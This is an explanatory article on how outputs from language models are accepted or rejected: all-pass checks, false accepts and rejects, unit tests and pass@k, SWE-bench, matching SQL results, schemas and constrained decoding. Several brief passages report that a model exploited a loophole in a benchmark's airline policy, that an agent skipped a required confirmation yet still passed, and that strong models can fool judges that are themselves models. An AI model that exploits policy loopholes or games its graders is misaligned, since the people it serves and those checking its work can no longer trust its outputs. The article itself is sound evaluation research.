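# How language-model outputs are accepted or rejected: unit tests, schema checks and all-constraints-satisfied success

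## What does it mean for a conversation's output to pass?

People often use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce an artifact, meaning a finished product such as a program, a database query or a completed form. The conversation may take many turns, but afterwards somebody will run the program or file the form, and the rest of the conversation will hardly matter.

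To measure how often a model succeeds at such work, developers usually write small tests that inspect each artifact and return true or false, rather than reading the artifacts one by one. These tests are called checks or, more formally, acceptance predicates. The validator is the whole system that finds the artifact in the model's reply, runs the checks and turns the results into a verdict of pass or fail.

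A validator first has to find the artifact in the response (answer extraction), because models tend to pad a solution with explanations and follow-up questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. A simulated user reveals a request piece by piece, and after each reply a second model sorts the response into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, meaning an explicit and complete solution. For answer attempts only, an extractor cuts out the code snippet or the number, and a task-specific evaluator scores it. Laban and Hayashi read several hundred conversations and found errors in the simulated user, the sorting or the extraction in fewer than 5% of them. In fewer than 2%, the error counted against the model under test. Such errors are rare, but a validator that misses the artifact rejects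 correct work without checking it.

### Five checks on an expense claim

Suppose a user back from a work trip to Zurich asks a model for a travel-expense claim in JSON, a plain-text format in which each value sits beside the name of its field. The first message gives the dates of the trip, 9 to 11 March 2026, and asks for a claim in euros. The second lists three receipts. By the third the user has looked at the receipts again and seen that they are in Swiss francs, so the currency must change and the figures must stay as they are. A good final reply contains this artifact:

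```json
{
  "currency": "CHF",
  "items": [
    {"date": "2026-03-09", "supplier": "Hotel Limmat", "amount": 420.00},
    {"date": "2026-03-10", "supplier": "SBB", "amount": 86.00},
    {"date": "2026-03-11", "supplier": "Gasthaus Krone", "amount": 54.00}
  ],
  "total": 560.00
}
```

The validator runs five checks on it:

- p₁: the text parses, so that a JSON reader can load it without an error;
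- p₂: it fits the schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values (here an amount must be a number, and a supplier or a date must be text);
- p₃: the total equals the sum of the items;
- p₄: the currency is CHF, the code for Swiss francs;
- p₅: every date falls within the trip.

Under the all-pass rule the artifact x succeeds only if every check returns true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and n checks in all,

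S(x) = p₁(x) AND p₂(x) AND … AND pₙ(x).

Many papers write the rule as a product of the values, which gives the same result. A single 0 makes S(x) equal to 0, however good the rest of the claim is.

The notation doesn't show where a check gets its facts. Adding up the items requires only the claim, but before a check can test the currency or the dates, someone must read the conversation and write "CHF" and the days of the trip into the check. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) make these inputs explicit. Their checks are Python functions that take the task, the model's output and any values extracted from that output, and return 0 or 1. They prefer a set of small functions to one large one because a small check is easier to interpret. In the expense claim, a developer who sees a 0 from p₄ alone knows at once that the model missed the last turn.

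The same rule is common in current practice. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, a task succeeds only if all its checks pass. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) score simulated customer-service conversations whose output is a changed record in a shop's or an airline's database. They multiply two 0-or-1 values, one for whether the final database is identical to the expected one and one for whether the agent's replies contain the required information, such as a refund amount. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has more of these components, and each task uses a subset of them. As a result, "there is no partial credit", as *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents on τ²-bench, puts it. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists weighted scoring, in which a combined score must reach a threshold, as an alternative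 to binary scoring, in which every grader must pass.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

If the total in the claim is changed from 560.00 to 506.00, the text still parses and fits the schema, because 506 is a valid number. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) explains that a validator can check a document without querying data elsewhere in it, so the schema language has no way to compare a total with a sum. Separate code, p₃, therefore makes that comparison. It returns 0, and the claim fails.

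If the total is correct again but the model writes "Hotel Limmat" as the supplier of the train ticket, all five checks return 1, because the schema requires only text in that field and no other check covers it. The claim passes even though it is wrong, so it is a false accept.

The opposite error, a false reject, occurs if the correct claim has its dates written the Swiss way, as 09.03.2026. The user never asked for a date format, and any clerk could read this one, but the programmer who wrote p₅ expected the year first, so the code cannot read the dates and returns 0. The result of the schema check could also depend on the software's settings. JSON Schema's *jsonschema validation* treats the keyword for formats such as dates mainly as an annotation, which software may enforce or ignore, so if the schema included that keyword, the same claim could fit the schema under one setting and not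 under another.

| Verdict | The claim does what the user asked | The claim does not do what the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Correct accept: the claim as printed above | False accept: the train ticket carries the hotel's name |
| Fail | False reject: dates written as 09.03.2026 | Correct reject: a total of 506.00 |

Research papers mostly call the two errors false positives and false negatives. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use "outcome validity" for the condition that a result is positive exactly when the task really succeeded, so neither error occurs. They would, however, count the date failure as a true one if the request had prescribed a format and the model had ignored it.

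Under the all-pass rule, a false accept happens only if every check misses the fault, while one badly written check is enough to cause a false reject. How often each error happens varies a good deal between benchmarks.

Sorting artifacts into the table's columns requires knowing which ones are correct, and that judgment often comes from another program. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take the verdict of each benchmark's own evaluator as the correct label. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes validators automatically. They also score these validators against official verdicts, but first discard the verdicts they cannot trust. For instance, they require that the official validator accept the reference solution (an artifact the task's creators consider correct) and that three repeated runs agree. They also examine by hand every case where the verdict contradicts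 the intended label. Without such checks, a reported false-accept rate may only measure how often two validators disagree.

### What the user wanted, what the request says, what the checks test

The supplier error and the date error have different causes. It helps to distinguish the user's goal, which was to be repaid, the request, which mentioned dates, receipts and a currency, and the checks, which test five properties. An artifact can satisfy any one of these and fail the other two.

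If the user had written only "change it to francs" in the last turn of the conversation, a model might have converted the euro figures at the day's exchange rate. It would have followed the request literally but produced a claim that nobody wanted, because the request didn't fully express the user's wish. The wrong supplier is a different problem, since the user did name the railway but none of the checks cover the name.

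The Qwen Team applies this distinction when screening programming tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes checking whether each task's instruction expresses the intended job clearly enough and whether the tests match the instruction. The tasks come from real code changes on GitHub, where part of the intent may be in offline discussions or maintainers' habits. Some instructions pointed to private Slack conversations, and some tests had a typo hard-coded as the expected output, so a correctly spelled answer would fail. The team used an automatic judge for both checks and compared its answers with those of human annotators. The judge's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was about 95 for the clarity of instructions and about 81 for the match between instructions and tests. The second check is harder because the judge has to work out from source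 code what the tests cover.

Some requirements are not stated in the task text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, company policy requires an agent to ask for confirmation before a refund and to report afterwards. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss such violations, and say that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. For example, an agent that returns an item without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy but still passes, because the database ends up exactly as expected.

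A check can also reject an output that is arguably good. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, and that the result served the simulated customer better than the expected one. The airline might not consider that result better.

Benchmark builders can narrow these gaps by controlling the request. Yao and colleagues wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that only one final database was possible, ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that models rarely or never solved. A request from a real person with three receipts and a half-remembered expenses policy may have more than one acceptable outcome.

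### Why use checks that return true or false?

Evaluators use these checks mainly because they save work. A person has to write the checks once, and after that each verdict takes almost no effort. Yao and colleagues describe their choice as accepting slow, careful annotation of the tasks in exchange for fast evaluation of the conversations.

The check should also be repeatable. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, converts the expected and actual databases to a standard text form, computes a short fingerprint of each (a SHA-256 hash) and passes the agent if the two match, so the same conversation always gets the same verdict. This strict comparison suits tasks with one right outcome. Callers can prove their identity in several valid ways, so EVA-Bench uses a separate, looser check for logins, which requires only that the expected login details be among the actual ones.

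The third use is training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the attempts that earn a reward are reinforced. This requires far more verdicts than people could supply, and a validator's 0 or 1 can serve directly as the reward. SpeechGym uses the same formula in training and evaluation.

A human grader, such as a clerk reading the expense claim, would probably question a train ticket sold by a hotel and would not care how the dates were written. Anthropic's guide treats expert human judgement as the standard of quality, but a slow and expensive one. A language model can also judge free wording and requirements that are hard to program, though it costs more than code, may give different verdicts on the same input and needs calibration against people. The guide recommends code where possible, models where necessary and people mainly for validation. This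 advice rests on practitioners' experience, not a measured comparison, though the Qwen Team reaches a similar view. It describes tests as cheap and fairly hard to exploit but covering "only a thin layer of intent", and model judges as capturing more of that intent but being easier for a strong model to fool.

The all-pass rule can be applied without code. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a language model judges a phone call against a list of assertions and returns pass or fail for each, with a written reason. The agent succeeds only if every assertion passes. An assertion can require the agent to verify the caller before disclosing anything, and the final state of a database would not show whether the agent did so in that order.

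### Task success before language models

Researchers on dialogue systems were scoring conversations by their output well before chatbots could write code. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) described a task as a table of attributes and values. For a train enquiry, the correct values might specify a train from Torino to Milano in the evening, at 8pm. A system that confirmed every detail and one that confirmed hardly any would get the same task score if both reached those values. *PARADISE* treated the length and awkwardness of the dialogue as separate penalties, and weighted task success and the penalties by how well they predicted user satisfaction.

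Their measure of success was graded. It pooled all the attributes over many dialogues and corrected the agreement with the keys for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) the agreement expected by luck. In their invented example one system gets 79.5% of the values right, for a κ of 0.777. A dialogue with three correct values out of four still adds three to the count.

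Later work moved to the stricter rule. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a set of about 10,000 written conversations between people playing tourists and clerks, some with goals that change midway when no hotel or restaurant fits. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) restates the criterion that a dialogue succeeds if, in every domain the user asked about, the last place or train offered meets the user's constraints and the system has mentioned every requested attribute, or slot, such as a phone number. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) likewise scores a session 1 if the system provides all the requested information and every booking matches the user's constraints, and 0 otherwise.

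Nekvinda and Dušek also found both errors from the expense claim in this older setting. The standard scripts replace names and numbers with placeholders before scoring, so a wrong venue name does not lower the score. Correct output could also be rejected, because the original database code did little to reconcile "4pm" with "16:00", although both refer to the same entry. When several places matched the system's search, some scripts picked one at random, so the same output could pass on one run and fail on another. After re-evaluating 13 systems, they concluded that the published scores were not directly comparable.

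## How do unit tests decide whether generated code is correct?

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers have long used unit tests to check their own work, and the same kind of test is usually used to decide whether to accept generated code.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for judging generated code by running it. Most researchers at the time scored code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but two programs can share hardly any text and still do the same thing. On four randomly chosen tasks, they plotted the BLEU scores, which measure overlapping wording, of correct and incorrect programs. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

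OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark has 164 short Python problems. Each gives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and comes with 7.7 tests on average. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems. The largest version of their Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt.

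Today's strongest models score 95% or more on HumanEval, and most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the dataset, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval as an example of a saturated benchmark, meaning that the leading models' scores are too close to rank them. HumanEval is still useful for comparing small models. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), for example, used it to test whether training on mathematics questions also improved the code of four models. Their scores started between 42.5% and 80.2% and rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

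### From reply to verdict

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns True if a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar and False otherwise. The model writes the first two lines below, and a developer has already written the three tests.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
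```

Here `year % 4` is the remainder when `year` is divided by 4, and `assert` stops the program with an error if the comparison after it is false.

The validator first has to extract the function from the model's output. Codex continued the text it was given, so Chen and colleagues only had to stop it when it began a new line with a word such as `def`, `class` or `print`, before it went on to write more functions. Replies from chat models need more work. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked five OpenAI models for HumanEval functions as plain code, JSON or XML. For a JSON reply, their extractor tries a normal JSON parser, then searches for the right key, then attempts an automatic repair, and finally treats the reply as plain text. Some models put an extra backslash before each line break inside the JSON, which left literal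 characters in the code instead of line breaks. Almost nothing passed until the extractor corrected this. The extractor also records which method worked on each reply, so that the researchers can tell a formatting failure from wrong code.

Next the validator runs the code, which nobody has read, in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, which gives the program imitations of the machine's resources instead of the real ones, and added firewall rules that blocked every network connection the experiment did not need. They were guarding against both careless and malicious code, since GitHub contains some of each.

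A program that never finishes would hold up the whole evaluation, so the validator stops any program that exceeds a time limit and counts it as a failure. The limit can affect results considerably. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds on APPS, a set of problems in the style of programming contests. At least one of 1,000 attempts passed for 3.70% of the interview-level problems. The figure would have been 7.94% if they had also accepted programs that gave no wrong answer but ran out of time on some test. Contest rules treat slow programs as failures, but a user who never mentioned speed might accept one.

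The tests run one by one within the time limit. For 2024, the remainder is 0, so the function returns True and the first assertion holds. A crash counts as a failure, as does a wrong value. A program fails if it gets even one test case wrong. For example, one of Codex's programs for recognising prime numbers tries every possible divisor from 2 upwards and returns True if it finds none, which is correct for every whole number from 2 onwards but wrong for 1.

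Under the all-pass rule, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. `is_leap` meets all three assertions, so it passes. The APPS paper had also reported the share of tests passed, because so few programs passed them all, but Chen and colleagues used only the all-pass rule.

The function is also wrong, because it returns True for 1900. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. The developer reasonably tested an ordinary leap year, an ordinary common year, and a century year in case the model had left out the special rule. But the century year tested was 2000, which is a leap year, so the faulty function returns the correct answer for it.

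### Several attempts at the same problem

A model usually writes different code each time it tries a problem, so one attempt is not enough to measure how often it succeeds. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts, where n is larger than k, counting the number c that pass, and calculating how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include a pass. This estimate varies less from one run to the next than making only k attempts and checking whether any passes.

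There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n. The number of selections that contain only failures is C(n−c, k), because all k must come from the n−c attempts that failed. The remaining selections contain at least one pass, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

With n = 10 attempts and c = 3 correct, seven attempts failed. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 2, 21 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45 = 0.533. For k = 8, the estimate is 1, because any eight attempts include at least one that passed. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

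A tempting shortcut is to take the observed pass rate of 0.3 and calculate 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51. This is too low on average, because it treats the second attempt as a fresh draw from the same ten, so it may pick the same failure twice. Chen and colleagues prove that their own formula has no such bias. Suppose each attempt passes independently with true probability p. Then c follows the binomial distribution, and the average value of the fraction in the formula is

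Σᵢ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs over the possible values of c. Writing out the factorials shows that C(n−i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n−k, i). The sum therefore becomes

(1−p)ᵏ · Σᵢ C(n−k, i) · pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ.

The terms of this last sum are the probabilities of all possible numbers of passes in n−k attempts, so they add up to 1. That leaves (1−p)ᵏ, the probability that k attempts all fail. With p = 0.3, n = 10 and k = 2, the true pass@2 is 0.51, but the shortcut gives 0.489 on average. This is because squaring the estimated failure rate adds, on average, the estimate's variance, p(1−p)/n = 0.021.

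Codex's score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% at k = 1 to 72.3% at k = 100. The higher figure applies to someone who already has the tests and can keep whichever attempt passes them. Chen and colleagues also considered a user who has to choose one of 100 attempts without tests. Using a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, they found that choosing the attempt with the highest average probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt and 77.5% for choosing with the tests. For someone who needs every attempt to work, the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts pass.

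The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, a low temperature, which makes the output less varied, gave the best pass@1, while a much higher one gave the best pass@100. A model's published pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different temperatures.

### Tests from real software repairs

HumanEval functions are self-contained and a few lines long. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from repairs to 12 widely used open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the pull request that the project's developers used to resolve it. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and here it includes both a fix and new or altered tests.

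To build a task, Jimenez and colleagues install the project as it was before the fix, add the developers' tests and run them. They then apply the developers' fix, which is the reference solution, and run the tests again. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it are called fail-to-pass, and those that pass both times are called pass-to-pass. They discard any task without a fail-to-pass test. They also discard tasks whose tests call a function or class that the fix introduced, because a model could hardly guess its name. Of about 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 remained after all the filters.

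The model receives the issue text and the whole codebase and returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The validator restores the old codebase, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs everything. If the patch doesn't apply cleanly, the validator tries once to repair its format. The issue counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as failed.

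Each group of tests catches errors that the other would miss. An empty patch changes nothing, so it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and fails the fail-to-pass tests. A patch that fixes the reported bug by disabling half of the module might pass the fail-to-pass tests but fail pass-to-pass tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the pass-to-pass tests check that the edit "has not inadvertently broken unrelated sections of the codebase".

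The model is given neither group of tests, so both are hidden. But the codebase normally includes the project's older tests, and an agent that searches it may find earlier versions of some pass-to-pass tests. The fail-to-pass tests come only with the developers' pull request.

A typical task has about 51 tests for existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check that the reported problem is fixed.

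When the benchmark appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by people, according to *Vibe Coding*. OpenAI had already stopped reporting results on that subset, partly because some of the subset's tests reject correct fixes (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

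### Matching the results of database queries

A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, produces a table, so a validator can compare tables instead of using assertions. The two dominant benchmarks are Spider, which has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and BIRD, which has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 larger and messier databases, by the count in *BASE-SQL* (2025). Each question has a reference query written by a person.

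*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), which introduced BIRD, defines execution accuracy as the share of questions for which the model's query and the reference query return identical results. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which follows BIRD's procedure with a limit of 30 seconds per query, turns each result into an unordered set of rows and requires the two sets to be equal. Because a set has no order and holds each row only once, a query can pass with its rows in the wrong order, even if the user asked for a sorted list, or with the wrong number of duplicates.

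Comparing query results avoids rejecting correct queries just because they are worded differently from the reference. Spider's official score still compared queries clause by clause in 2020, and Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, put its rate of such errors at 2.5% on average across 21 submitted systems and 8.1% for the worst affected.

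Execution can err in the other direction. Take the three receipts from the Zurich trip as a database table, and the question "Which suppliers charged more than 80 francs?" The first query below is right and the second is not:

```sql
SELECT supplier FROM items WHERE amount > 80;
SELECT supplier FROM items WHERE date < '2026-03-11';
```

Both queries return Hotel Limmat and SBB, because the two more expensive receipts happen to come from the first two days. If someone adds a 6-franc coffee on 10 March, the results differ because the second query also returns the café.

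To find out how common such coincidences are, Zhong and colleagues changed one detail at a time in Spider's reference queries, for instance by replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34" or by dropping a condition. They made an average of 94 altered queries per reference. On a single database, about 5% of the altered queries returned the same result as the original. With 1,000 randomly filled databases, fewer than 1% did, and some of those were equivalent to the original. Because running every query on 1,000 databases is slow, they kept only the few databases that exposed a difference no other had shown.

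A wrong query is more likely to match the reference query by coincidence when the result is empty. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many different wrong queries return nothing when a database holds little data, and they all match a reference query that returns nothing. The reference query may also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues found one in Spider that selected cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. No number satisfies that condition, so any query with an empty result would pass.

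Proving that two queries agree on every possible database would rule out coincidental matches, but no general method for this exists. *SpotIt* (2025) describes a narrower method that limits the number of rows per table and searches all databases within that limit for one on which the queries differ. The method found such databases for generated queries that had matched the reference on BIRD's official data. If the search finds nothing, the queries could still differ on a larger database.

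### Where expected results come from

Every test needs a way to determine the right answer. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. For `is_leap`, the developer knew the answers and typed them in. HumanEval's examples also use hand-written answers. Writing answers by hand works for small functions, but it is slow and covers only the cases somebody thought of.

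Another approach takes the expected answers from a reference program, as the SQL benchmarks do with their reference queries. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) applies this approach to whole applications. A model receives a working program and its manual, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. To create the tests, a separate agent runs the original on many inputs and records its output, its exit codes and the files it produces. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original does not pass every time, and any that a dummy program passes. The median task has 770 tests. The model cannot see them, but it can run the original any number of times to observe the expected behaviour.

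In ProgramBench, the original program is correct by definition because the task is to copy it. Elsewhere, the reference code may have faults, and generated code must then reproduce them to pass the tests. Chen and colleagues collected about 40,000 training problems by recording the inputs and outputs of functions in open-source projects while the projects' tests ran. Each recorded output became the expected answer, even if it was wrong. Some functions also gave different results when run again, or had descriptions too vague to implement. To remove such problems, the team had Codex attempt each one 100 times, dropped those it never solved, and repeated the check several times.

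When nobody knows the exact answer, a test can check a property that any correct answer must have. For example, a sorting function must return the same items it received, in sorted order. A route through 1,000 cities should visit each city once, which is easy to test. It is much harder to test whether the route is the shortest possible, so the test may cover only part of the request.

Random inputs, which testers call fuzzing when they use them in large numbers, supply many more cases but no answers. They need a reference program or a property to go with them. The faulty `is_leap` shows how the methods compare:

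| Source of the expected result | Test | Outcome for the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 2024, 2023 and 2000 | Passes |
| Reference program | Python's own `calendar.isleap`, compared on 1900 | Fails |
| Stated property | Any year gives the same answer as the year 400 years later | Passes |
| Stated property | Any 400 consecutive years include 97 leap years | Fails, with 100 |
| Random inputs and a reference program | 100 years drawn at random from a 400-year span | Fails with a probability of about 53% |

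Both properties are true of the real calendar, but only one of them exposes the fault.

### Why finite testing cannot prove a program correct

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. Given a correct program and any finite list of tests that it passes, a programmer could add a line that returns a wrong answer only for one input the tests don't cover. The altered program would pass the same tests, so passing them does not prove that a program is correct.

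The argument fails only if the tests cover every possible input. That is feasible for a function that takes a day of the week, but a function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Random testing gives weaker assurance. If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, then N independent random tests all miss the fault with probability (1−ε)ᴺ. `is_leap` is wrong for three years in every 400, so a tester would need 398 random years for a 95% chance of catching the fault. This calculation assumes the tester draws from a full 400-year cycle. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests drawn only from that period would never reveal the fault.

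Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't establish that it is correct either. ProgramBench's test-writing agent checks which lines of the original program its tests run and adds tests for the rest, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of tests never captures a program's full behaviour. A single test runs the only line of `is_leap`, so line coverage is complete even if nothing tests for the rule the model left out.

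A validator might instead analyse the code without running it, but Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, limits what this can achieve. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, rather than how its text looks or how long it takes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. "Gives the right answer for every year" is such a property, so a validator that takes arbitrary programs as input cannot always judge them correctly, even for this small task.

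The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A proof that a leap-year function with the full century rule is correct takes only a few lines, and an automatic checker can handle many programs if it may return "don't know" for the others. The theorem also does not apply if there are finitely many inputs and a time limit stops every run, since a validator could then in principle try every input. But a proof requires an exact statement of what the program should compute. One sentence is enough for leap years, but a user who asks for "a script that tidies up my expenses" has not supplied such a statement.

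## What does a schema check establish about a form or record?

For a form or a record, a developer can write down part of what a correct answer looks like in advance, as a schema. Suppose an assistant arranges meetings by filling in a JSON record, and the developer has written this schema for it in the JSON Schema language:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["title", "start", "duration_minutes", "attendees"],
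  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "title": {"type": "string"},
    "start": {"type": "string"},
    "duration_minutes": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 5, "maximum": 480},
    "room": {"enum": ["Aare", "Limmat", "Rhine"]},
    "attendees": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["name"],
        "properties": {"name": {"type": "string"}}
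      }
    }
  }
}
```

To be valid, the record must be an object, meaning a set of named fields, and must contain the four fields listed under `required`. The room is optional, but if present it must be one of the three names. The duration must be a whole number from 5 to 480. The attendees must form a list with at least one entry, and the validator applies the inner schema to each entry, so one attendee without a name makes the whole record invalid. The `additionalProperties` line rules out fields that the schema doesn't mention. Without it, a model could add a field called `catering` and the record would still be valid. An empty title passes because the schema only requires the title to be a string.

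JSON Schema has keywords for more complicated conditions, but nearly all of them compare a value with a constant in the schema. Checking how one value in the record relates to another, or to something outside the record, usually requires code.

| Condition | What can test it |
|---|---|
| The start has the form of a date and time | Schema, with `pattern` |
| An online meeting has a link | Schema, with `if` and `then` |
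| The end time equals the start plus the duration | Code that reads all three fields |
| Every attendee works at the company | Code that searches the staff directory |
| The duration is the one the user asked for | Code that has the expected value or the conversation |

The end time needs code for the same reason as the total in the expense claim. The last condition is the hardest to program. If the value should appear word for word in a source text, as an invoice number does, code can search for it. The search fails if the user wrote "half an hour" and the record correctly contains 30.

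### Blocking invalid output during generation

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a program called a grammar engine uses the record written so far to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and the next token is drawn from them.

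Suppose each room name is a single token and, after writing `"room": "`, the model gives "Limmat" a probability of 0.5, "Lakeside" 0.3 and "Aare" 0.2. The schema does not permit "Lakeside", so the engine removes it, and the probability of "Limmat" rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The finished record will name a permitted room even if the user asked for Lakeside.

If a constrained-decoding engine works perfectly, every record fits the schema, so the schema check cannot separate right records from wrong ones. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small models on short arithmetic, logic and similar problems. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs fitted the schema. Constrained decoding raised this to 100%, which would look like a great improvement to anyone tracking only validity, but the share of outputs that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

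Real engines are less reliable than this. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on most of its 9,558 schemas, which come mostly from real software. On a set of GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the best engine, Guidance, produced valid records for 41% of the schemas. OpenAI's engine did so for only 9% because it rejected most of the schemas, but every record it did produce was valid. An engine can also be too strict and block valid records, or too loose and let invalid ones through. On the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories, XGrammar was too loose at least once in 38 categories and Guidance in one. The software has changed since these January 2025 results, but it is still sensible to run an ordinary validator on the finished record.

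### Does a required format make models reason worse?

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that language models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format. Researchers have since disagreed about how general the effect is and whether it comes from asking for a format or from the software that enforces it.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Six open-weight models answered 61.5% of mathematics, science and logic questions correctly in free text. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average when the prompt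 asked for a format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for one model. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 25.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-8B, while the request alone changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. But when Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks, it did at least as well with each of four engines as without one. On school mathematics, for example, its score rose from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. The schema and the prompt must matter a good deal, since results for the same model differ so much.

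There is also a proof that enforcement does no harm under certain conditions. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and assume that the correct answer Y* satisfies the constraint. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to Y*. Because the engine divides by Zₜ at each step, the probability of the correct answer becomes

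P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

Zₜ is never greater than 1, so the division can raise the probability but not lower it. In tests on eleven open-weight models, the largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that ruled out impossible answers, such as one requiring exactly four letters when the task called for four.

The proof depends on Nguyen and colleagues' decision to count an answer in the wrong format as wrong. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model would write 89,000 where the format allows only digits. If the engine blocks the comma, the model might add another zero and end up with 890000. A validator would reject both answers, so its count of correct answers would not change, but a person would have accepted the first. The proof also covers only constraints on the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constraining the reasoning as well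 can either help or hurt.

How much accuracy a model loses when it must answer in JSON also depends on how hard the task is for it. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four models on 100 difficult competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both free text and JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON, largely because it reached the output limit before it finished. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the output limit. On problems from another competition, AIME, the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven fewer problems out of 133.

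Haiku 4.5 was among the models whose scores did not drop in the tests by Lee and colleagues, which used a format with fields for the reasoning and the answer. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and also required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. When Fan kept these requirements but let Haiku answer in prose, it scored 80.7%, so most of its drop in Fan's test came from having to write JSON while solving the problem.

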